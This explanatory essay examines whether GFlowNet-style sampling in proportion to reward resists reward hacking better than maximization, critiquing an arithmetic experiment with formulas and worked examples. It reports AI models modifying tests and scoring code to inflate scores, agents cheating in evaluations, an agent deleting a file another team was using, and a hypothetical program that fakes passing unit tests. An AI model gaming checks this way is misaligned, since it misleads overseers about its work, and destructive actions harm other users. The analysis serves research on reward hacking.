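# Whether sampling in proportion to reward makes language models less prone to reward hacking

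## What is reward hacking, and how does sampling differ from maximizing?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the score, while doing badly at the task the score is meant to measure. It affects language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers use scores to train them. The usual methods push a model toward whatever answers score highest. A less common family of methods, including one from drug design, trains a model to give every answer some probability and to produce higher-scoring answers more often. If the score contains errors, a model that spreads its probability this way might exploit them less than a model trained only to maximize the score. It is hard to say whether this is true in general, partly because "sampling in proportion to reward" can mean at least three different things.

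### Answers, probabilities and rewards

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, and a random draw picks one. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, write as

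p(w₁ … w_N) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_N | w₁ … w_{N−1})

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Although the model predicts one token at a time, it thus defines a distribution over whole answers to a prompt, and training on rewards changes that distribution. The model before this training is called the base model.

A reward is a number that scores a complete answer. An answer's true reward is the quality people want from it, and nobody has a formula for that. Developers instead train on a proxy reward, a score they can compute that only approximates the true reward.

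The proxy is often a learned reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reduces many different judgments to a single number, so an authoritative tone or neat formatting can raise the score by itself if raters tended to approve of it. When developers replace the human raters with another language model acting as a judge, the proxy misses whatever that model misses. Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and check the outputs, so they can miss errors that occur only on other inputs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts them as proxies, along with the automatic checkers used for mathematics, which usually ignore the intermediate steps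 and sometimes misread the answer.

Small errors in a proxy can have odd results. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona. It happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, OpenAI fine-tuned new models on those outputs, and the habit spread through several versions.

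### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward by exploiting its errors while losing true reward. The clearest examples come from code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, set models tasks in software development and AI research. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that tried to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, often successfully. Telling a model to stop may not help much. In METR figures reprinted by Rogero, the rate of hacking was 80% under the original prompt and 70% when the prompt included "Please do not reward hack."

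How often models cheat varies widely. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios: 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a file that another team was still using. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear relationship between capability and cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, though every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*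 attributes the differences between models largely to how developers trained them. The training objective may therefore matter, but comparing commercial models cannot isolate its effect, because they also differ in data, size and much else.

Overoptimization is the same problem plotted as a curve. As training or selection pushes the proxy reward up, the true reward rises at first and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" reward, as the true reward. They labeled pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models on the labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized against the proxies using either reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model step by step toward answers that score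 well, or best-of-n, which draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

To express how far each method had moved the model, they used the KL divergence. For a new model π and a base model π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sum runs over all answers y. It is zero when the two models agree on every answer, and it grows as the new model concentrates on answers that the base model seldom gives. For best-of-n they computed it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward under best-of-n followed

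gold reward = d · (a − b·d)

where a and b depend on the proxy and the reward of the base model counts as zero. The curve climbs, peaks at d = a/(2b), and is back where it started at d = a/b. They chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it on an experiment that went up to n = 60,000.

A better proxy raises the peak gold reward, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons each. The best gold reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. More data therefore helps but probably won't eliminate reward hacking, which is one reason to look at how models use the reward.

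### What a maximizer aims at

Maximizing means finding the model with the highest expected proxy reward, Σ π(y) · r(y). Without any constraint or penalty, the best model by this measure puts all its probability on the answer with the highest proxy reward (answers that tie for the highest can share it in any way). If that answer ranks highest because of an error in the proxy, the model will give it every time.

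In practice, maximization is always limited. Developers stop training early, or they subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, usually a multiple of the KL divergence. Best-of-n can choose only among the n answers that the base model produced. The word "maximizer" covers all of these methods, though they differ a good deal in how strongly they optimize the proxy.

### Three meanings of "in proportion to reward"

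A sampler aims at a whole distribution, with each answer's probability fixed by its reward. The literal version sets

π(y) = R(y) / Z

where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. An answer with twice the reward comes up twice as often. Rewards have to be positive for this to work, and their zero point matters. Suppose one answer has reward 4 and another has reward 1. The better one is four times as likely. Add 10 to both rewards and it is only 1.27 times as likely, although nothing about the answers has changed. This is awkward for learned reward models, whose scores, as Gao and colleagues note, have no fixed zero. To favour high rewards more strongly, one can raise R to a power β.

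The exponential version makes π(y) proportional to exp(β·r(y)). Here β is the inverse temperature, a term from physics, and it sets how sharply probability follows reward. At β = 0 all answers are equally likely. Each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e^β, which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 4, and as β grows without limit the sampler turns into the unrestrained maximizer. Adding a constant to every reward now changes nothing. (Some papers use β for the reciprocal, so that a large β means a weak preference.)

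The tilted distribution brings in the base model:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(β·r(y))

At β = 0, the tilted distribution is the base model, and a larger β shifts it toward answers with high reward. Aouad and colleagues use this distribution as an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so samplers and maximizers are less distinct than their names suggest.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A prompt asks for a function that sorts a list, and unit tests supply the proxy reward. The four possible answers are correct code, nearly correct code, broken code, and code that recognises the tests and fakes a pass. The proxy reward is accurate for the first three but far too high for the fourth, which the base model writes once in a hundred attempts.

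| | Correct | Nearly right | Broken | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| True reward | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Base model | 30% | 50% | 19% | 1% |
| Proportional to R | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Proportional to R⁴ | 23% | 5% | <1% | 72% |
| Proportional to exp(βr), β = 1 | 24% | 9% | 3% | 64% |
| Proportional to exp(βr), β = 4 | 2% | <1% | <1% | 98% |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 56% | 34% | 5% | 5% |
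| Tilted, β = 4 | 35% | 1% | <1% | 64% |
| Unrestrained maximizer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Each probability in the tilted row at β = 1 is the base probability times e raised to the reward, divided by the total of these products. The products are 6.03 for the correct code, 3.69 for the nearly right code, 0.52 for the broken code and 0.55 for the fake. Their total is 10.78, so the fake's probability is 0.55/10.78, or 5%.

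Every sampler in the table produces the fake less often than the unrestrained maximizer, but some only slightly less. The exponential sampler at β = 4 still produces it 98% of the time. The tilted sampler at β = 1 does much better than the others because the base model rarely writes fakes. This protection weakens as β rises, and by β = 4 the tilted sampler has overoptimized the proxy. The average proxy reward rises from 2.13 in the base model to 2.61 at β = 1 and 3.63 at β = 4, while the average true reward rises from 2.09 to 2.41 and then falls to 1.07.

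The example makes the two versions without a base model look better than they should in one way, because it contains only one broken program. Real prompts allow a vast number of bad answers. With 1,000 broken programs, each with reward 1, the literal sampler would write broken code 99% of the time. The tilted distribution doesn't have this problem. If the base model's 19% probability of broken code is spread over 1,000 programs, they still receive 5% in total at β = 1.

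### GFlowNets

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are models trained to sample in proportion to a positive reward. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced them with drug design in mind. In that field, a computer's score is a cheap proxy for laboratory tests, which are themselves a proxy for clinical trials. A maximizer would end up with a single molecule, but chemists need a varied batch to test, so that an error in the score about one family of molecules does not ruin the whole batch. In the main molecule experiment, the score was a neural network's prediction of how strongly a molecule binds to a certain protein. The GFlowNet found more than 1,500 distinct molecular frameworks with a score above 8, against fewer than 100 for a rival sampling method called MARS. Its 1,000 best molecules were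 also less alike than those from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm (average similarity 0.44 against 0.62). Both results measure variety among molecules that the proxy rates highly. That variety is useful in drug design because laboratory tests later rule out the molecules that don't work, whereas someone who gets a single answer from a chatbot has no such tests to rely on.

A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, and its possible routes are like a network of water pipes. Water enters at the start, divides at each choice, and drains out at the finished objects, with an amount R(x) leaving at object x. Training adjusts the flows until as much comes into every junction as goes out. A model that chooses each step in proportion to the flow then produces x with probability R(x)/Z. In *Trajectory balance*, Malkin, Jain and colleagues replaced the check at each junction with a single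 check on the whole sequence. For text, which a model can write in only one order, their training loss is [log( Z·π(x) / R(x) )]². If the loss is zero for every possible sequence, the model samples exactly in proportion to R, though real training only approaches that point. The guarantee holds even if R is a poor measure of quality, so a perfectly trained GFlowNet still samples an overrated answer in proportion to its inflated score. Researchers have begun to fine-tune language models this way, but calling a model a GFlowNet doesn't specify which of the three distributions it is trained to match, because R can be any positive function, including exp(βr) or the base model's probability times exp(βr).

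So it makes little sense to claim that sampling reduces reward hacking without specifying the maximizer it is compared with, the value of β, and the base model. In the sorting example, best-of-100 returns the fake whenever it appears among the 100 draws, which happens 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% of the time, almost exactly the rate of the tilted sampler at β = 4. Best-of-4 returns it 4% of the time, slightly less often than the tilted sampler at β = 1. Matching the two methods' KL divergence alone doesn't make the comparison fair, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization.

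## What was claimed for GFlowNet fine-tuning, and does its experiment support it?

In 2023, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models with a GFlowNet objective and claimed that this makes a model robust to errors in its reward, or "robust to the misspecification of the reward". They argue that reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few modes, or regions of high-reward answers, and neglect the rest, which is called mode collapse. If the reward contains an error, the model may settle on a kind of answer that the reward overrates. A GFlowNet aims to cover every mode in proportion to its reward, so it should not produce only overrated answers. Hu and colleagues cite a theorem about a related form of reinforcement learning in support.

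The paper's ethics statement suggests future research extending the idea to fine-tuning with human feedback or another external reward, where "diverse sampling can help prevent 'reward hacking'". None of the paper's experiments used human feedback.

### Matching a correct reward

Hu and colleagues first illustrate the method on a task with a known target distribution. They prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. GPT-J strongly favours some numbers over others. After PPO, it wrote valid numbers but kept most of the bias. This is expected if every valid number earns the same reward, because changing how often each one appears doesn't increase the reward. GFlowNet fine-tuning almost removed the bias. The KL divergence from the uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

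The experiment shows that the method can match at least a simple target, but its reward was correct, and the claim is about rewards that are wrong. Suppose a bug gave the number 37 ten times the reward of each of the other hundred numbers. An exact sampler would write 37 in 10/110, or 9%, of its answers, while a maximizer with no penalty would always write 37. If the bug instead multiplied the reward by 10,000, the sampler would write 37 in 99% of its answers. A sampler that covers every mode can therefore still give the good ones very little probability if the reward overrates a bad one by enough.

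### The argument for a "Scientist AI"

Yoshua Bengio, one of Hu's co-authors, later made a related argument with a different group in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). The paper proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could serve as a guardrail by blocking an AI agent's proposed actions when they are too likely to cause harm.

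They attribute reward hacking to maximizing imperfectly specified goals. They argue that maximization can lead to any locally optimal policy, whereas "reward matching" is meant to find all the ways in which reward can be high. Their system would similarly maintain several interpretations of its instructions, since any one of them might be mistaken or contain a loophole.

The protection in this scheme comes from averaging. If a safety rule has two equally plausible readings, and an action is harmless under one and certainly harmful under the other, a guardrail that averages over both puts the probability of harm at 50% and blocks the action. A system that drew one reading at random and acted on it would take the action half the time. Someone who takes a single answer from a GFlowNet-tuned language model is relying on that kind of random draw.

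Bengio and colleagues also warn that if someone asks the system for action plans, sampling the most probable ones "might mimic reward maximization", and they note that changing the temperature can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer. They offer an argument and a research plan but no experiment on reward hacking, so the evidence for the original claim has to come from Hu's paper.

### The arithmetic experiment

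That evidence comes from one task, in which GPT-J had to solve addition and subtraction problems such as 6 − 0 − 4 − 8 with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. The model could write only numbers and operators. Whenever it wrote an equals sign, the calculator evaluated the two-number expression before the sign and inserted the result. Hu and colleagues call the series of steps a rationale, and a correct one for this example is 6 − 0 = 6, 6 − 4 = 2, 2 − 8 = −6.

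The training set had 1,000 sums with answers but no steps, plus 50 demonstrations that included the steps. All of these sums had three or four numbers. The test also included sums with five numbers, to see whether the model could handle longer problems than it had trained on.

The proxy reward for a rationale was the probability that GPT-J itself gave to the rationale followed by the correct answer. This proxy was poor because GPT-J sometimes gave wrong rationales a very high probability. To improve it, Hu and colleagues added three worked examples before the question when computing the reward. Accuracy on the test questions can stand in for the true reward.

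| Accuracy (%) | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples in the prompt | 10.2 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-J, 20 examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet, 50 demonstrations | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
| GFlowNet, 25 demonstrations | 48.8 | 56.8 | 24.6 |
| GFlowNet, 10 demonstrations | 58.6 | 52.3 | 20.2 |
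| GFlowNet, no demonstrations | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

With all 50 demonstrations, the GFlowNet beat every other method by a wide margin. It also did much better on problems with four numbers than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy worked solutions, so it had probably learned to do more than imitate the demonstrations. PPO did badly even though its rationales earned high rewards. They were useless because they mostly repeated the question and never called the calculator. Hu and colleagues attribute PPO's failure partly to overoptimization of a flawed reward, and the GFlowNet's success to its robustness.

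PPO's rationales look like reward hacking. It is harder to tell whether PPO overoptimized, because its final accuracy on three numbers was three times that of GPT-J without examples. Hu and colleagues report accuracy only at the end of training, so PPO's accuracy may have peaked and then fallen, or improved slowly throughout.

Hu and colleagues also did not match the optimization pressure on the two models. PPO had a KL penalty with a coefficient that starts at 0.2 and adapts during training. The GFlowNet had a "reward temperature" that fell from 1.1 to 0.5. Lowering this temperature raises the reward to a higher power, so the exponent β rose from about 0.9 to 2. The paper does not report how far either model moved from GPT-J or what average reward each reached, so we can't tell whether the GFlowNet exploited the reward less at the same pressure or was under less pressure.

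### What the demonstrations contributed

The GFlowNet had another advantage that has little to do with its target distribution. Its training loss applies to sequences from any source. In his 2023 talk *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, Bengio points out that GFlowNets can therefore learn from data produced by other means without reweighting. He adds that they won't discover the modes unless their training policy explores.

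Hu and colleagues used this freedom to mix new rationales from the current model, rationales sampled from it at a different temperature, and old ones from a replay buffer, which stores sequences for reuse in training, in each training batch. They started the buffer with the 50 demonstrations, so the GFlowNet trained on correct rationales from the beginning.

Standard PPO learns from text the model has just generated. Hu and colleagues list their PPO settings, including the batch size and learning rate, but don't say whether they also gave it the demonstrations. PPO probably had to find correct rationales without them, guided only by the three worked examples in the reward.

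The bottom row of the table gives the GFlowNet's results without demonstrations. Its accuracy was lower than PPO's at all three lengths. I would treat this as only weak evidence that it is worse, because the rows with fewer demonstrations have no error bars and look noisy (accuracy on three numbers falls from 58.6% to 48.8% as the demonstrations increase from 10 to 25). But there is no sign that the GFlowNet did better than PPO without demonstrations.

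Hu and colleagues suggest that good rationales are very hard to find unless the buffer already contains some. That is plausible, so the demonstrations may account for most of the gap between the GFlowNet and PPO.

Seeding the buffer also helped in another of their tasks, classifying sentences from movie reviews as objective or subjective. With 20 labeled examples, accuracy was 81.1% when they seeded the buffer and 68.7% when they did not, although in this task the seeds were rationales that the model itself had generated.

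The arithmetic experiment therefore lacks a control in which a reward maximizer starts with the same 50 demonstrations. Hu and colleagues could have run PPO on the supervised fine-tuned model, which solved 72.1% of the three-number sums before any reward training. The ability to learn directly from demonstrations is a strength of GFlowNet training, but it is different from the ability to resist errors in the reward.

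### Would an exact sampler have solved the sums?

The rewards raise a bigger problem for the claim. Hu and colleagues print three of PPO's rationales beside correct ones from the GFlowNet, with the logarithm of each reward. The last column below gives the difference as a ratio of rewards.

| Question | PPO's rationale | Log reward, PPO's rationale | Log reward, correct rationale | Ratio of rewards |
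|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 9 + 8 | 1 − 9 − 8 | −13.17 | −27.75 | 2.1 million |
| 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 | 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 | −2.39 | −11.72 | 11,000 |
| 7 − 5 + 8 − 0 − 6 | 7 − 5 + | −1.22 | −7.99 | 870 |

(In their conference slides, Hu and colleagues give the first question as 1 − 9 − 8, which would make PPO's rationale an exact copy of it.)

A model that sampled exactly in proportion to this reward would repeat the question, "8 + 7 + 2 + 7", about 11,000 times as often as it would write the correct rationale that begins with 8 + 7 = 15. There are at most 144 ways to add four numbers two at a time, and even if all of them scored as well as this one, the model would still repeat the question 78 times for every correct rationale it wrote.

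The actual training target was probably even more lopsided. β was 2 by the end of training, which squares the ratios if the printed rewards leave out that exponent. The smallest ratio would then rise from 870 to about 760,000. At test time, Hu and colleagues sampled from the GFlowNet at a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60/40 choice between two tokens into roughly 98/2, and combined ten samples into one answer. This procedure favours whatever the model already considers most likely, so an exact sampler would have repeated the question almost every time.

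Yet the GFlowNet got 75.4% of the four-number sums right. Unless the three printed examples are very unusual, its output was far from the target distribution, and that is why it got so many sums right.

The demonstrations offer a likely explanation. A GFlowNet's loss covers only the sequences that come up in training. All three of PPO's rationales depart from the correct ones after the second number, where an equals sign should come. A model that had learned from the demonstrations to write an equals sign there would seldom produce the repetitive strings, so its loss would seldom reflect the reward they earn. In their paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues describe a general weakness of such training, which is that a network can miss a whole mode if it never visits it. They worry about missing a good theory, whereas in the arithmetic task the missing mode would be the faulty, repetitive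 strings. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) also reports that GFlowNet-tuned language models remain prone to mode collapse, and attributes this partly to replay buffers that skew the training data.

This explanation is incomplete because the GFlowNet also trained on its own samples. Since it began as a copy of GPT-J, some repetitive strings probably turned up early on. In the movie-review task, the buffer kept only the rationales with the highest rewards. If the arithmetic buffer worked the same way, the repetitive strings should have displaced the demonstrations. The GFlowNet's five-token minimum might have excluded strings like "7 − 5 +", which has four symbols, but not "8 + 7 + 2 + 7", which has seven. Hu and colleagues do not report how often such strings appeared during training, so it is unclear why the GFlowNet avoided them.

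The GFlowNet-tuned model did not avoid every error in the reward. Asked for 7 + 3 + 4 − 9 + 9, it wrote 7 + 3 = 10, 10 − 9 = 1, 1 + 4 = 5, and left out the final 9. In other cases it miscopied a number or a sign. Hu and colleagues suggest that such near misses receive as high a reward as correct rationales, so the model learns to produce them. A proportional sampler should produce overrated answers in this way, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is robust to them. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not fix miscalibration in the underlying model, and in this task the reward was wrong because GPT-J was miscalibrated.

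One could separate the effect of the target from that of the demonstrations by putting PPO's repetitive strings into the GFlowNet's replay buffer alongside the correct rationales. If training then worked as designed, the GFlowNet would learn to repeat the question, and its accuracy would collapse.

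## Does a sampler aim at a different model from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty?

The PPO model that did so badly at arithmetic was trained with a KL penalty, as is usual when developers train language models on human feedback. Under such a penalty, the best possible model samples from a tilted distribution, which shifts the base model's probabilities toward higher-rated answers without always choosing the top-rated one. A GFlowNet is trained to match the same distribution if its reward includes the base model's probabilities.

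### The best model under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the model π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected proxy reward, and the second is a charge for moving away from the base model. A larger β makes the charge smaller. The solution turns out to be the tilted distribution,

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(β·r(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

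r(y) = (1/β)·[ log( π*(y)/π₀(y) ) + log Z ]

Now substitute this into J. The terms containing π₀ cancel, which leaves

J(π) = (1/β)·log Z − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so J reaches its maximum only when π = π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity. The argument requires Z to be finite, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that it always is when the reward has an upper limit. That paper traces the result to control theory work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which language model researchers largely rediscovered.

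In the sorting example at β = 1, the base model has J = 2.13. A model that always writes correct code has a higher reward, but its KL penalty of log(1/0.3) brings its J down to 1.80. A model that always writes the fake has a penalty of log(1/0.01) and a J of −0.61. The tilted distribution has the highest J of the four, at 2.38. At β = 4 the penalties are a quarter as large, and always faking has a higher J (2.85) than always writing correct code (2.70). The tilted distribution, which fakes 64% of the time at this β, again has the highest J, at 2.96.

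The derivation also shows that an exact sampler of the tilted distribution, π*, is an efficient maximizer, because it earns the most proxy reward that any model can at its distance from the base model. If another model stayed as close to the base model but earned more proxy reward, its J would be higher than that of π*, which is impossible.

### The tilted distribution as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the tilted distribution as the result of updating a belief on evidence. The base model is the prior, exp(β·r) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, π* then describes what the base model would write given that the text is inoffensive. (They use β for the reciprocal.)

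This interpretation helps explain why a high β is risky. Suppose a classifier gives one text a 90% chance of being inoffensive and another a 30% chance. At β = 1, the update triples the odds of the first text relative to the second. At β = 4, it multiplies them by 81, as if four independent classifiers had given the same probabilities. But there is only one classifier, so the update counts any mistake it makes four times.

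Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. An error in the reward affects the target because it amounts to false evidence, and even a perfect Bayesian update on false evidence gives a bad posterior. A better sampling algorithm can only improve the approximation.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward from what they call distribution collapse. Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning would train the model to give only the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward were perfect. Hu and colleagues link the two problems in their argument for GFlowNets, but preventing collapse doesn't correct a flawed reward. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that language models can exploit errors in the reward models used to train them.

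### How a GFlowNet arrives at the same distribution

The trajectory balance loss, in the general form that Malkin and colleagues give it, is

[ log( Z·P_F / (R(x)·P_B) ) ]²

P_F is the probability that the model takes the series of steps that built the object x. Z is a number that the model learns during training, as its estimate of the total reward of all objects. P_B matters when several series of steps lead to the same object, because it divides the object's reward among them. Text has only one route to each answer, so P_B is 1 and P_F is simply π(y). If the reward is R(y) = π₀(y)·exp(β·r(y)), the loss becomes

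[ log Z + log π(y) − log π₀(y) − β·r(y) ]²

The first two terms measure how much flow the model sends to the answer, and the last two measure how much it should send. Squaring the difference penalizes too much flow and too little alike. If the loss is zero for every answer, then Z·π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(β·r(y)). Summing both sides over all answers shows that Z is the correct normalizing constant, so π is the tilted distribution.

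In the sorting example at β = 1, the base model writes the fake 1% of the time, while the target is 5%. With the correct Z, the fake has the largest loss of the four answers, 2.6. GFlowNet training would therefore make the fake more common.

The two methods are even closer when the GFlowNet trains on answers it has just generated. The quantity inside the square is log(π/π*), apart from any error in Z, and its average over the model's own answers is KL(π ‖ π*). Malkin and colleagues prove that minimizing the loss on such answers is equivalent to minimizing a KL divergence, which for text is KL(π ‖ π*). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the same divergence, and on average both methods push the model in the same direction at every step.

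The loss that Hu and colleagues used in the arithmetic experiment, subtrajectory balance, also has a counterpart in reinforcement learning. It applies to every stretch of an answer as well as the whole, and they note that for text it is equivalent to the objective of path consistency learning, a reinforcement learning method from 2017. *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (Gritsaev, Morozov and colleagues, 2024) describes more general results. Tiapkin and colleagues proved that training a GFlowNet with a fixed P_B is a form of entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, and Deleu and colleagues derived the main GFlowNet losses from path consistency learning.

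Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. With log R as the reward, it maximizes

Σ π(y)·log R(y) − Σ π(y)·log π(y)

If R includes the base model as above, this expression equals β·J(π), so it has the same solution as the KL-penalized problem. The condition that P_B be fixed always holds for text, but it is a real restriction for molecules, which a model can assemble in many orders. Ordinary entropy regularization would favour molecules that can be assembled in more orders. GFlowNets avoid this problem, which does not arise for language models.

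### What still differs

Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty aims at a different model, one that always gives the top-rated answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, which a KL penalty only counteracts. But a run without a penalty may still pass through the sampler's targets. Suppose that during training the log ratio of any two answers' probabilities changes at a steady rate equal to the difference in their rewards. After time t, the model is the tilted distribution with β = t, so stopping earlier gives a smaller β. Real training follows this path only roughly.

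A GFlowNet's reward can also leave out the base model. Aiming at exp(β·r) alone is the same as penalizing distance from a uniform distribution over all possible answers, most of which are gibberish. The arithmetic reward included the base model, because the probability of a rationale followed by the correct answer is the probability of the rationale times the probability of the answer given the rationale. With no extra exponent, the target was therefore a tilted distribution, with the log-probability of the answer given the rationale as the reward and β = 1.

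This makes it harder to treat the comparison with PPO as a test of one kind of method against another. If PPO's reward was the logarithm of the GFlowNet's reward R, its starting penalty coefficient of 0.2 gave it a target proportional to π₀·R⁵, while the GFlowNet's target was R² by the end of training. PPO's target would then have been much sharper, and a GFlowNet with the same target would have had the same incentive to repeat the question.

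Learning from stored answers can determine which answers a model discovers, as the demonstrations probably did in the arithmetic task, but it doesn't change the distribution that gives zero loss. It also isn't unique to GFlowNets, because path consistency learning can use stored answers too.

The stopping point matters for both methods. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approaches the Bayesian posterior only as it converges, and that in practice using an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

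### When the shared target is itself narrow

The case for GFlowNets assumes that a model which matches its target will cover many kinds of good answer. That depends on the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings produce targets with a single dominant mode, so a model can lose its variety by learning exactly what the objective specifies. The reason is visible in the ratio between two answers a and b under the tilted distribution:

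π*(a)/π*(b) = [ π₀(a)/π₀(b) ] · exp( β·(r(a) − r(b)) )

A weak penalty makes β large, so small differences in reward produce very large differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low penalty coefficient, which corresponds to β = 1,000. If one answer scores 0.01 higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, even if the difference is only an error in the proxy.

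When two answers earn equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model. Equal rewards are common in mathematics and programming, where every answer that passes the checker may earn the same reward. If one correct solution is 100 times as likely as another under the base model, it is also 100 times as likely under the target, whatever the value of β.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It proves that the optimum under a KL penalty gives some probability to every answer the base model can produce, and infers that the model cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but that probability can be very small. In the sorting example at β = 4, the probability of broken code is less than 0.01%.

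GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, which raises the reward of good answers that the base model rarely writes until they are as likely as a good answer that it writes often. They report more variety with no loss of quality, in language models and in models that design molecules. With a flawed reward, however, the method could make hacking worse. If it counted every answer with a proxy reward of at least 3 as good, the tilted distribution at β = 1 would give the fake the same probability as the correct code, and the fake's share would rise from 5% to 37%. This is because the method removes the base model's biases, including the low probability of writing the fake, which had limited the hacking.

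### Overoptimization under a KL penalty

Since the two methods can share a target, experiments on reinforcement learning with a KL penalty are also evidence about samplers. Gao and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 2022. Their proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, while the gold reward model had 6 billion. They trained each main proxy on 90,000 comparisons. The language model they optimized usually had 1.2 billion parameters.

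One of their printed examples shows best-of-n applied to a single question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 draws, it picked a rambling description of a tornado. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold reward fell to −0.34. With 30,000 draws, the proxy picked a pothole, which had a higher gold reward than the sponge. Results on single questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

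For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted was

gold reward = d · (a − b·log d)

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b take different values from those for best-of-n. The gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to the base model's level at d = e^(a/b). The peak therefore comes 37% of the way to that point, compared with halfway for best-of-n. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which delays the peak and raises it. A larger language model made little difference to where it came: models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence.

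These main runs had no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues tested penalties of various strengths in a separate experiment, with a language model and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the penalty increased the proxy reward, as the derivation above would suggest, but did not measurably increase the gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward was therefore like that of stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

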